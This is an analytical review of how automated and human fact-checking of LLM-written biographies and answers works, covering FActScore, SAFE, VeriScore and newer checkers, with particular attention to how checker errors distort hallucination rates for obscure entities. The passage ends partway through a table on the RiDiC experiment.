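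Annotators were instructed to rely only on English Wikipedia, not their own knowledge, but to search all of it, following links to other pages where necessary. The automated checker uses only the subject's own page. This difference probably matters most for obscure people, whose pages are short and whose careers may appear mainly in articles about a team, a newspaper or a film.

Annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant, in which case they did not check it. Some irrelevant claims had nothing to do with the request, as when one system was asked about John Estes and described the actor William Estes. Others depended on an earlier claim that annotators had found unsupported. In a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, annotators found no support for the claim that she appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so they marked the claim that the program is a TV show as irrelevant, even though it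 is true.

Two people independently labeled 10% of the material. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. The published label shares imply kappas of roughly 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. This is good agreement, but it leaves some noise in the human labels used to evaluate the machine. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, an actor who produced one music video, "was a producer". Another 21% were annotation mistakes, and 5% arose because the annotators had two different people in mind, Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. Min and colleagues did not report agreement by rarity, so the labels for obscure people could be noisier.

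### What the labels showed about rare people

By the annotators' count, factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

These scores treat irrelevant claims as errors. Averaged over all 183 requests, 64.9% of PerplexityAI's claims were supported, 11.1% were unsupported and 14.8% were irrelevant, and refusals made up the remaining 9.3%. The published score is 64.9% divided by the 90.7% of requests that it answered, which leaves irrelevant claims in the denominator. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85%, ChatGPT's to about 65% and InstructGPT's to about 49%. PerplexityAI would gain the most because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. About a quarter of its biographies contained such material, compared with around 1% for the other two systems.

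ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most popular people to 16% for the rarest, so its error rate rose roughly fourfold. The error rate had risen 1.8-fold in the earlier study of short questions that counted training documents. PerplexityAI's precision halved from the most popular people to the rarest, even though it could search the web. This was surprising because earlier work on short questions had found that retrieval kept accuracy fairly steady for rare entities.

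People assigned these labels, so a language model's checking errors can't explain the decline, but people make mistakes too. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13, and another seven were unsupported because the relevant pages didn't mention something they should have if it were true. Five were subjective, one was irrelevant, and one came from an error in Wikipedia. The annotators were wrong about the remaining three, typically because they had missed information outside the subject's own page. One had rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which isn't in his article but is confirmed in the newspaper's.

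### True claims that Wikipedia leaves out

Some of the fall could also come from gaps in Wikipedia. To test this, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about people in the two rarest bands and looked for evidence anywhere on the web. They found evidence for three, including the claim about Hibo Wardere's memoir. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information available elsewhere.

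Three in 30 matters because unsupported claims about rare people are very common. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 claims about people in the rarest band, and Wikipedia supports 16 of them. If a tenth of the other 84 are true, that adds about eight, for a total of 24 true claims, a third of which Wikipedia doesn't support. Using Wikipedia as the knowledge source would then produce a false rejection rate r of about 0.33, even if the checking program made no mistakes.

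This estimate is very uncertain. With a sample of 30, anywhere from 2% to 27% of the unsupported claims could be true, which would mean Wikipedia misses between 10% and nearly 60% of all true claims. The calculation also ignores irrelevant claims and applies a rate from the two rarest bands to the rarest one. Still, even if 27% of the unsupported claims were true, ChatGPT's precision for the rarest people would rise only from 16% to about 38%, far below the 80% it achieved for the most popular. Most of the decline therefore seems to be real, unless many true claims about the rarest people have no evidence online.

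*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study of training methods meant to make models more accurate, found much larger gaps. It checked the same biography claims against both web search results and the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all of the claims that the articles supported. This check used only the subject's article, whereas the annotators in 2023 could browse all of Wikipedia. A machine made both sets of verdicts, so some of the claims with web support may be false.

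The choice of evidence source changed which methods looked helpful. FactGRPO and FLAME scored below the untrained base model when the evidence came from the web and above it when the evidence came from Wikipedia, although only FactGRPO's advantage on Wikipedia was statistically significant. Hallucination rates measured against Wikipedia can therefore be misleading even when used only to rank systems.

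### Four ways to automate the verdict

Human labeling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automated estimator. They compared four ways of deciding whether a claim is supported:

- The checker sees only the claim and the question "True or False?", and answers from memory.
- The checker also sees the five best-matching passages from the subject's Wikipedia page.
- A separate model hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates how probable the hidden token is, given matching text in Wikipedia. The claim passes if the average probability is high enough. The paper calls this nonparametric probability; "word matching" will do here.
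- The claim passes only if both the retrieval method and word matching support it.

The checker was either ChatGPT or a small version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The table shows the three writers' precision, in percent, as measured with each arrangement. The coin-toss baseline randomly marks half of all claims as supported.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
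|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieval | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval and word matching | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA, from memory | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA, with retrieval | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Word matching alone | 57.3 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA, retrieval and word matching | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
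| Coin toss | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Without evidence, ChatGPT was a very lenient checker. It put InstructGPT's precision at 82.1%, almost double the human annotators' figure. Even if it accepted every claim the annotators had marked as supported, it must also have accepted at least 69% of the rest to reach that total. For the biographies ChatGPT wrote itself, the minimum is 76%. The higher minimum fits the idea that a model tends to accept its own fabrications, but it isn't proof, because the two models may have made different kinds of mistakes.

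Retrieval lowered ChatGPT's estimate of InstructGPT's precision to 47.6%, within about five points of the annotators' figure. It did not help LLaMA's averages in the same way. With retrieved passages, LLaMA overstated InstructGPT's precision by 14 points and ChatGPT's by 17.

The paper's abstract puts the estimator's error below 2%, but that is true only if one picks the best variant for each model that wrote the biographies. LLaMA with retrieval and word matching was off by 1.4 points on InstructGPT's biographies and 0.4 on ChatGPT's, but by 9.9 on PerplexityAI's. ChatGPT with retrieval was off by 0.8 points on PerplexityAI's biographies, but by 5.1 on InstructGPT's and 6.8 on ChatGPT's. Someone evaluating a new model has no human score to help choose between the variants. Min and colleagues sensibly recommend running both and reporting their correlation, but a high correlation doesn't show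 which variant's score is closer to the truth when the two differ.

FActScore suggests two reasons why adding word matching made the scores too low for PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI often copied text from human writers. A large share of its claims were also supported, which would matter for any strict checker.

The estimator was tested outside biographies only once, on ChatGPT's summaries of just ten research papers. It checked the summaries against a collection of papers on language processing and estimated a precision of 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from the human labels.

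### A good average from unreliable verdicts

The error figures above compare averages, so false acceptances can cancel false rejections. An evaluator can therefore have a low error even if it misjudges many individual claims. The coin toss came within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT, closer than LLaMA with retrieval, even though its verdicts are random.

Min and colleagues therefore also scored the individual verdicts, using a measure called F1 that focuses on unsupported claims:

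F1 = 2 × correct rejections / (all rejections + all unsupported claims)

A perfect checker scores 100%. A checker loses points both for rejecting supported claims and for missing unsupported ones.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from memory | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieval | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA, with retrieval | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
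| LLaMA, retrieval and word matching | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| Coin toss | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| Rejecting every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |

By this measure, LLaMA with retrieval does much better than the coin toss, and ChatGPT with retrieval is the best checker for all three writers. LLaMA with word matching has a more accurate average for ChatGPT's biographies because its false acceptances and false rejections are more evenly balanced, while most of the mistakes made by ChatGPT with retrieval are false acceptances.

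The two tables together allow a rough estimate of the error rates. The F1 score for rejecting every claim implies that about 411 of every 1,000 claims in ChatGPT's biographies were unsupported. LLaMA with word matching approved 58.7% of claims, so it rejected 413 per 1,000. Its F1 of 70.5% implies that about 290 of those rejections were correct, so it accepted about 121 unsupported claims and rejected about 123 supported ones. Nearly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, although its average score was off by less than half a point.

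The same arithmetic for ChatGPT with retrieval gives 106 false acceptances and 44 false rejections, or about 15% of verdicts wrong. Two human annotators disagreed on 10% of such claims, so this checker's error rate was not far above the rate of human disagreement. Both estimates assume that the two tables cover the same claims, which is only approximately true. The F1 scores for PerplexityAI imply that 18% of its claims were unsupported, while its human score implies 28.5%, probably because irrelevant claims count in only one of the tables.

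These error rates distort the results for rare entities even if the checker handles them no worse than famous ones. For LLaMA with word matching, r is about 0.21 and f about 0.29. If both were constant across the five bands, this checker would report ChatGPT's precision as about 69% for the most popular people and 37% for the rarest. The annotators found 80% and 16%, so the checker would miss half of the gap between the two groups despite having nearly the right overall average. Under the same assumption, ChatGPT with retrieval, with r at about 0.07 and f at 0.26, would report 79% and 36%. That implies a hallucination rate of 64% for the rarest people, compared with the annotators' 84%.

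F1 is also a problem when comparing results by rarity, because it rises when more claims are unsupported. A checker that rejects every claim scores 71.4% on InstructGPT's biographies and 30.9% on PerplexityAI's. In the rarest band, where 84% of ChatGPT's claims lacked support, it would score about 91%. A checker's F1 could therefore be higher for obscure people even if it were no better at judging claims about them.

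### Why the checker got claims wrong

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with retrieval. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another five, the checker gave the wrong answer because of other passages, but the right one when given only the relevant passage. Two claims made sense only in context, and one human label was wrong. In the remaining case, the checker had the right passage but misjudged it.

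Missing evidence is a hard problem for this design because some claims, such as an actor's appearance in a film, can only be refuted by reading a whole page. A better search method did not help much. Three retrieval systems had F1 scores within a point of one another, presumably because each searched only a single page.

This could make obscure people either harder or easier to check. The five passages total around a thousand words, enough to include all of a short biography. The checker then receives the full page and can detect that a claimed award is absent. For a celebrity whose page is 20 times as long, it receives only a small part. On this reasoning, missing passages should lead to false acceptances less often for obscure people.

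On the other hand, a short page omits more, so the checker is more likely to reject claims that an annotator could confirm elsewhere in Wikipedia. If the page doesn't address a claim, the checker may also rely on what sounds plausible. For example, Samuel Oboh's name misled LLaMA about his nationality even when it had passages to read, but word matching rejected the false claim. Adding word matching improved the LLaMA models' F1 scores but slightly lowered ChatGPT's, and Min and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was less influenced by prior associations with names. This one example doesn't show how often names mislead a checker, or whether they do so more often for rare entities.

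The paper's closest thing to a comparison by rarity is its test of a different method, SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published the same year. SelfCheckGPT consults no documents. It has the model that wrote the biography generate several more versions, and accepts a claim if most of them support it. Manakul and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as retrieval. Min and colleagues found it clearly worse, with an F1 of 66.0% on InstructGPT's biographies against 78.7% for LLaMA with retrieval. They think the likely reason is that the earlier test used better-known people with long Wikipedia pages. If so, a checker without documents loses accuracy on obscure people, but the two studies also differed in other ways, and neither team tested the explanation by comparing well-known and obscure people within its own data.

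### No breakdown of the checker's errors by rarity

Min and colleagues did not report the estimator's error by rarity. The averages and F1 scores pool all five bands, so they don't show whether the estimator did better or worse on the rarest people, although the researchers had the labels needed to find out. The decline from 80% to 16% comes from human labels and measures the accuracy of ChatGPT's writing.

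No later reanalysis appears to have filled this gap. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) ran four newer open models on the same human labels and reported results for each writer, but not by popularity. The table compares their results with those of the two best checkers from the original study. The last column is the difference between the scores for PerplexityAI and InstructGPT.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap |
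|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieval (2023) | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA, retrieval and word matching (2023) | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

Every checker understates the difference between the worst writer and the best, and Qwen's scores show only a third of it. Some of the shortfall may come from how the human scores count irrelevant claims, but imperfect checkers should also shrink the difference. Gemma and Llama 3.1 both overrate InstructGPT and underrate PerplexityAI, as one would expect if checkers mostly err by accepting false claims when many claims are false, and by rejecting true claims when most are true. ChatGPT's biographies of famous and obscure people differed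 by 64 points, more than twice the difference between the worst and best writers, so a checker could understate that difference by more points.

The newer models weren't clearly better than the old ones. Adding up the errors for the three writers gives 12.2 points for Gemma and 13.4 for Llama 3.1, compared with 12.7 for ChatGPT with retrieval in 2023. Olmo overstated all three scores, by between 11 and 25 points. (The paper's text describes some of these errors as going the other way, but the scores leave no doubt.)

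Lage and Ostermann also scored biographies by ten models for which there are no human labels. For the same GPT-4 biographies, precision was 73.1% with the original ChatGPT checker, 59.9% with LLaMA and word matching, and 50.1% with their own combination, in which Olmo splits the text into claims and Gemma checks them. The new scores still correlated above 0.99 with each of the older sets, and the order of the models barely changed. These checkers are therefore much better at ranking models of very different quality than at measuring how often a model is wrong.

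A more recent study, *TriQua* (2026), tested checkers on the 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the original study. It reports the correlation between machine and human scores and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between them. Its method reduced that error by roughly 4–10% compared with VeriScore, an earlier checker. If the error is calculated for each biography, as the correlations suggest, this is a stricter test than comparing overall averages, because a score that is too high for one person can't offset one that is too low for another. Errors within a single biography can still cancel. The correlation is harder to interpret because human scores for these biographies depend strongly on popularity, so a program that gave famous people high scores and obscure people low ones would also correlate with the annotators, even without reading the biographies.

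The labels have further limits as a standard. Each claim is labeled separately, so a biography that mixes facts about two people with the same name can earn a perfect score, as *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out. The labels also record only whether Wikipedia supports a claim, so a checker that searches the wider web, such as Google's SAFE, can be marked wrong when it finds evidence that Wikipedia lacks.

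Splitting the existing verdicts by rarity would take little work, because the public data include the name of every biography's subject and the popularity measure is easy to recompute. The results would be imprecise, because each writer has at most about 37 biographies in a popularity band and claims from the same biography are often right or wrong together. The data would be enough to detect a large difference in the false acceptance rate between the most and least popular people, but probably not a difference of a few points.

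## Web-search checkers compared with human verdicts

Annotators of the FActScore biographies decided whether Wikipedia supported each claim. Many newer checkers search the web instead, so they can confirm true statements about obscure people that Wikipedia leaves out, but they also retrieve repetitive and unreliable text.

### How SAFE checks a claim

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Like FActScore, it starts by having a language model split an answer into claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe the steps that follow:

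1. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might yield the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing that the film is *The Devil's Advocate*.
2. The model decides whether the claim is relevant to the original request, and drops it if not.
3. The model writes a Google query, and the program collects snippets, the short extracts shown under each link, from the top three results. By default it does this five times per claim.
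4. The model reads the collected snippets and labels the claim as supported or not.

Rewriting matters more here than in FActScore, where claims are checked only against the subject's own page, so it is clear who "he" is. The relevance check is more questionable. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE's first steps, run on five texts, discarded 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. In an answer to a question about the insides of beautiful castles, SAFE discarded the construction dates of a castle used as an example. Discarded claims aren't scored, so this step can change a hallucination rate even when every verdict is correct.

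### Was SAFE better than people?

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with FActScore's human annotators on about 16,000 claims. They agreed on 72% of the claims, and in a sample of 100 disagreements SAFE was right in 76, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. SAFE was about 20 times cheaper than the annotators. Wei and colleagues concluded that language models "can achieve superhuman rating performance".

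The 72% agreement with annotators is only about 12 points higher than a program would get by accepting every claim. Going by the published averages for the three systems, about 60% of claims in the FActScore data are labeled as supported. The argument for "superhuman" performance therefore depends on the 100 disagreements.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, wrote on Twitter that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. That is a little unfair to these annotators, who had passed a qualification test and had experience in fact-checking. A more serious problem is that they were judging whether claims were supported, rather than whether they were true. They correctly labeled the claim about Hibo Wardere's memoir "not supported", but a reviewer judging its truth would side with a checker that had found the book through Google.

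The annotators' agreement with one another suggests how much this mattered. If SAFE was right in 76% of the disagreements, which covered 28% of the claims, then about 21% of the human labels were wrong by the reviewers' standard. If annotators had made these errors independently, two people labeling the same biography would have disagreed on about a third of its claims. They actually disagreed on between 4% and 12%, depending on which system had written it. A second annotator must therefore have been likely to repeat most of the wrong labels, which points to the annotators' shared instructions and knowledge source. Some of the claims may also have been hard ones that misled everyone in the same way.

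SAFE's verdicts were often closer to the truth than human labels based on Wikipedia, but the comparison doesn't show that SAFE would outperform the same people if they could also search the web.

### Annotators with the whole web

In a fairer test, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had three university students label all 786 claims in 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, with full access to the internet. The students first trained for 40 minutes and labeled 50 practice claims. All three gave the same label to 685 of the 786 claims, and their Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.77. The majority label served as the standard.

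The team also tested its own checker, BAFE, which works in two stages. First, a LLaMA model compares the claim with a Wikipedia page, and the claim passes if the page supports it. Otherwise, a second model rewrites the claim, sends one query to Google, and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. A claim that fails both stages counts as an error.

| Checker | Agreement with the majority label | Cost per biography | Minutes per biography |
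|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE's agreement was 12 points higher than in the earlier comparison, as one would expect if the restriction to Wikipedia had caused many of the disagreements. But the mix of labels had also changed. The kappa and the number of unanimous claims imply that the students labeled about 76% of claims as supported, assuming they had only two labels to choose from. A program that accepted every claim would have agreed with them equally often, which is better than FActScore's checker and only eight or nine points below SAFE.

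Kappa roughly corrects for this. If SAFE approved about the same share of claims as the people did, its kappa would be about 0.4 against the Wikipedia-based labels and 0.6 against the students' labels. BAFE's would be about 0.7, close to the students' agreement with one another.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a checker with one query would do better than a checker with five. The first is that Wikipedia offers connected text, whereas search snippets often lack context. The second is that extra searches mostly return duplicates and noise that distract the model. In one of their examples, SAFE had to check whether the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches repeatedly returned the line "75 wins & 50 nominations", which covered awards of every kind. SAFE misread the 50 as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. In another example, it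 rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes several stage productions, but the snippets did not, and some carried Google's note that the words "career" and "plays" were missing from the page.

These examples offer some support, but the comparison changed several things at once. BAFE reads Wikipedia first, uses page titles as well as snippets, and strips out Google's "missing" notes. Any of these could account for some of the five-point difference. Annotators in Song and colleagues' study judged how useful each search result was, and their findings only partly support the idea that more results add little. The first result helped settle 35.6% of claims and the tenth only 13.3%, but the sixth to ninth each still helped with 27% to 29%. Running BAFE with five queries instead of one would test the explanation directly.

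BAFE's design could also make it behave differently on obscure subjects. The web search only checks claims that fail the Wikipedia stage, so it can correct false rejections but not false acceptances. For a famous person with a long page, the Wikipedia stage can confirm most of the true claims. For someone with a two-paragraph page, many more claims should need to be checked against search snippets, and for someone without a page, all of them would. The 89.3% comes from people with Wikipedia pages, so it may be too high for those without one.

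Zhao, Liu and colleagues drew the names for their 18 biographies from the FActScore list, which spans five levels of popularity, but they reported only overall agreement. The biographies would have averaged fewer than four per level, too few for a useful breakdown.

### VeriScore and the claims nobody could settle

Song and colleagues built VeriScore to extract only claims that someone could plausibly verify. FActScore and SAFE, which were designed around biographies, extract everything, including opinions and trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore uses each claim as a single Google query and shows a language model the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. The claim passes only if the results support every part of it and contradict none.

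Three annotators labeled 320 claims drawn from eight kinds of material, including biographies, history questions and continuations of recent books. All three labeled a shared set of 50 and agreed unanimously on 82% of them, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.73. They labeled 55% of the 320 claims as supported, 3% as contradicted and 42% as inconclusive. The version of VeriScore that runs on a small open model scored an F1 of 0.84 against these labels.

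The annotators read the same search results as the program, so their agreement with it measures how well the program reads snippets, not whether the snippets contained the right evidence. Song and colleagues took a closer look at 15 claims labeled inconclusive. Two were too vague to check, and one, about a software framework, was confirmed further down a page that the search had already found. They searched again for the other 12 and found weak evidence against one and nothing on the rest. VeriScore counts all of these as unsupported, since it merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one label. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

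Researchers still use VeriScore widely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure of accuracy, with GPT-5 in place of the models that Song and colleagues tested. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used it to score long answers from models trained with five different methods. That study found that VeriScore, like other checkers of this type, counts supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the request. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the models that wrote long answers. This could matter for obscure subjects, because a model with little information about a minor actor can fill its answer with true statements about the films he appeared in.

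*VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster successor to VeriScore that was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so its agreement with VeriScore is not independent evidence that it agrees with people. Song and colleagues do not appear to have broken down VeriScore's agreement with their annotators by the subject's popularity.

### How many unsupported claims get through

The students labeled about 24% of claims unsupported, and SAFE disagreed with them on 15.5% of all claims. If every disagreement had been a false acceptance, SAFE would have accepted almost two-thirds of the unsupported claims and still agreed with the students 84.5% of the time. The two examples above were false rejections, so the real figure was lower, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine by how much.

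In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured false acceptance directly on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labeled claims. The table also gives macro-F1, the average of a checker's F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims. A checker that accepts everything does badly on this measure no matter how many of the claims are true.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
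| Qwen3-8B, no search | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 74.1 | 35.9% |

FIRE keeps searching until it can decide a claim. EAVer, the team's own system, is a small model trained on worked examples of fact-checking. It has the best score on both measures but still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims (f = 0.36). At that rate, if a model invented half of its claims about obscure people, EAVer would understate its hallucination rate by about 18 percentage points, minus whatever it adds back by rejecting true claims.

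The rates are not strictly comparable, because each checker splits the text into claims differently and Zheng and colleagues could score only the claims that resembled one on the human list. FIRE's claims matched that list much less well than EAVer's (an F1 of 32 versus 74), so the two checkers were scored partly on different claims.

Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, had a higher macro-F1 than SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and VeriFastScore, all of which could search. A strong model can evidently check the kind of facts in this test well from memory. That advantage would probably shrink for subjects the model has read almost nothing about, but Zheng and colleagues report results only for the whole set, so the test can't confirm this.

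The same gap matters for EAVer, which groups claims by subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about the whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching; otherwise it runs a targeted search and applies the results to the group. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports that a similar checker, FaStFact, also uses confidence to skip unnecessary searches. This saves a great deal of money, and EAVer used about 3 searches per answer where SAFE used 107. However, well-known and obscure subjects may go through different procedures. Obscure subjects get the search they need if the model's confidence is well founded, but if it is confidently wrong about a minor figure, perhaps because the name suggests a nationality, it does not search. When a search returns the wrong person, the mistake can affect every claim in the group.

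### An audit of rejected claims

WildHallucinations applies FActScore's method to web pages collected for each entity. To test its checker, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues picked 50 entities at random and manually reviewed the claims that the checker had marked as unsupported in answers by three models. Some of these claims were true, but the checker had either failed to retrieve the relevant passage or had the passage and still given the wrong verdict.

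| Writer | Missed evidence | Wrong verdict | Total not real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 14.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.6% | 11.1% | 26.7% |

So between a fifth and just over a quarter of the supposed hallucinations were the checker's errors. Better retrieval would fix only about half of those errors. A separate study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), lists 33 claims for which a checker found all the evidence in the answer key but still concluded that there was not enough information. In one, the evidence described a film as science fiction, and the checker reasoned that this did not exclude horror. Under a rule with only two labels, such a verdict counts as a rejection, which is an error only if the claim is true.

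Zhao, Goyal and colleagues also examined 119 rejected claims from Command R and Command R+, two models that search the web before answering. They attributed 44% to the models misreporting the right page and another 4% to the models retrieving irrelevant pages, so fewer than half of these "hallucinations" were clearly the models' fault. The checker was at fault in 28%. For example, it rejected the statement that a camera's touch screen has 4.2 million dots when the page said 4,200,000. A further 18% came from web pages that contradict each other, such as one that calls the computer scientist Dongmei Zhang a deputy managing director at Microsoft Research Asia and another that calls her an assistant managing director.

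The audit covered only rejected claims, so it doesn't measure false acceptances, which the FaStFact-Bench results suggest may be the larger problem. The team also didn't split the results by rarity, although this would have been easy because about half of the entities in the full collection have no Wikipedia page. The samples were probably small, since the percentages in the table match 7 errors in 27 claims, 7 in 36 and 12 in 45. If those were the counts, the true share of errors for Claude 3 Haiku could be anywhere from about 11% to 46%.

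Zhao, Goyal and colleagues respond that the proportions are similar across models, so the errors affect all of them roughly equally. This is a reasonable defense for ranking models. If about a quarter of every model's rejected claims are true, correcting for this lowers every hallucination rate by about a quarter and leaves the order unchanged. Applied to the models' overall scores, the correction would lower GPT-4o's rate from 7.7% to about 6.2% and Llama-3-70B's from 13.0% to about 9.5%. The order could still change if false acceptances differed between models.

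The defense doesn't apply to comparisons between famous and obscure entities. The audit measured the share of rejected claims that are true, which depends on the writer's accuracy as well as the checker's. Suppose a checker accepts no false claims, and an audit finds that a quarter of its rejections are wrong in each group. If 95% of the claims about famous entities are true, the checker wrongly rejects only 1.8% of those true claims. If half of the claims about obscure entities are true, it wrongly rejects 33% of them. The checker would then be almost 20 times as likely to reject a true claim about an obscure entity, even though the audit result is the same for both groups. An audit by popularity would also need to count the true claims that the checker accepted.

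### What a high percentage can hide

Studies often defend a checker by saying that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when people often disagree. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust* (2026), two graduate students labeled 200 claims from the FActScore data. GPT-5-nano agreed with them 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The paper cites this as support for using the model as a judge. But at least one student was wrong on each of the 27% of claims where they disagreed, so the result shows only that the model disagrees with either student no more often than they disagree with each other.

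Human labels can be even less reliable when the claims are debatable. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, reports an agreement of 0.39 among experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A fact-checker reviewed over 200 of these cases and found that 60% were either correct rejections or meaningfully ambiguous. Like the review of SAFE's disagreements, this one covered only disputed verdicts, so it couldn't find claims that the judge and the experts both got wrong.

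Near-perfect agreement can be just as uninformative. In *To Call or Not to Call*, a study of when language models should use tools such as web search, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models about 500 entities from real ChatGPT conversations, 238 of which have no Wikipedia page. Examples include Adréa, a singer, and CDA01, part of the model number of an electrical component. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them with web search. It was told to mark a claim as correct only if it was clearly correct, and as incorrect if uncertain, which makes it more likely to reject true claims when the web has little information about them.

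To validate the checker, three annotators marked whether they agreed with each of its verdicts on 100 responses. They agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. The first two agreed with each other on 99.8% of claims.

These figures don't prove that the checker is excellent, because someone who clicked "agree" every time would have produced almost the same result. The third annotator objected to 7.9% of the verdicts and the first to only 0.3%, so the first must have accepted nearly all of the verdicts that the third thought were wrong. Once corrected for chance, the third annotator's agreement with the other two was close to zero. Either the third was too strict or the others accepted verdicts too easily, and the percentages don't show which. The checker's real error rate could be well under 1%, or 8%, or higher if all three missed some mistakes.

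The task format probably contributed, because these annotators saw the machine's verdict and decided whether to object. That is easier to do without searching than labeling a claim oneself, especially when the name is unfamiliar. The students who tested SAFE and BAFE labeled each claim themselves, and their labels were then compared with the machine's. Wu and colleagues call their exercise a limited validation check and say it is not evidence that the judge is nearly perfect.

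Their 500 entities are otherwise close to what a study of rarity needs, since almost half lack a Wikipedia page and most return few search results. But the endorsement rates combine entities with and without a page. Separate rates would not have helped much, because two of the three annotators objected to almost nothing. If annotators labeled the same claims without seeing the machine's verdicts, their labels would allow a direct comparison of the two groups.

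## Experiments that keep the answers and change the evidence

Even without human labels for each tier, researchers can learn something about a checker by scoring the same answers twice with different evidence. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the score comes from the evidence or from how the checker handles it. The RiDiC paper reports such an experiment on its test set of rivers, natural disasters and car models of known popularity, although it mainly studies the writing models.

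### One set of answers, three pools of evidence

Braslavski and colleagues picked 1,000 entities of each type. The head includes the Yangtze and the Honda CR-V, and the tail includes the Pequonnock River, the 2010 Salang avalanches and the Moskvitch 402, a Soviet car. They asked GPT-5, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to write about each. The English answers averaged roughly 10 to 20 sentences and 25 to 34 claims.

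Their checker follows the FActScore design but uses one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, both to split the answers and to verify the claims. For each claim, the program picks the five best-matching paragraphs from a pool of evidence, and the model decides whether at least one of them supports the claim. The team tried three pools:

- the entity's own Wikipedia page
- that page plus the top ten results of a Wikipedia search for its title
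- a pool with the pages that link to the entity, which the team collected only for the tail because pages about rare entities often contain little

The table shows GPT-5's factual precision in English.

| Subject | Evidence | Head | Torso | Tail | Head minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Own page | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Rivers | With search results | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
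| Rivers | With linked pages | – | – | 0.52 | – |
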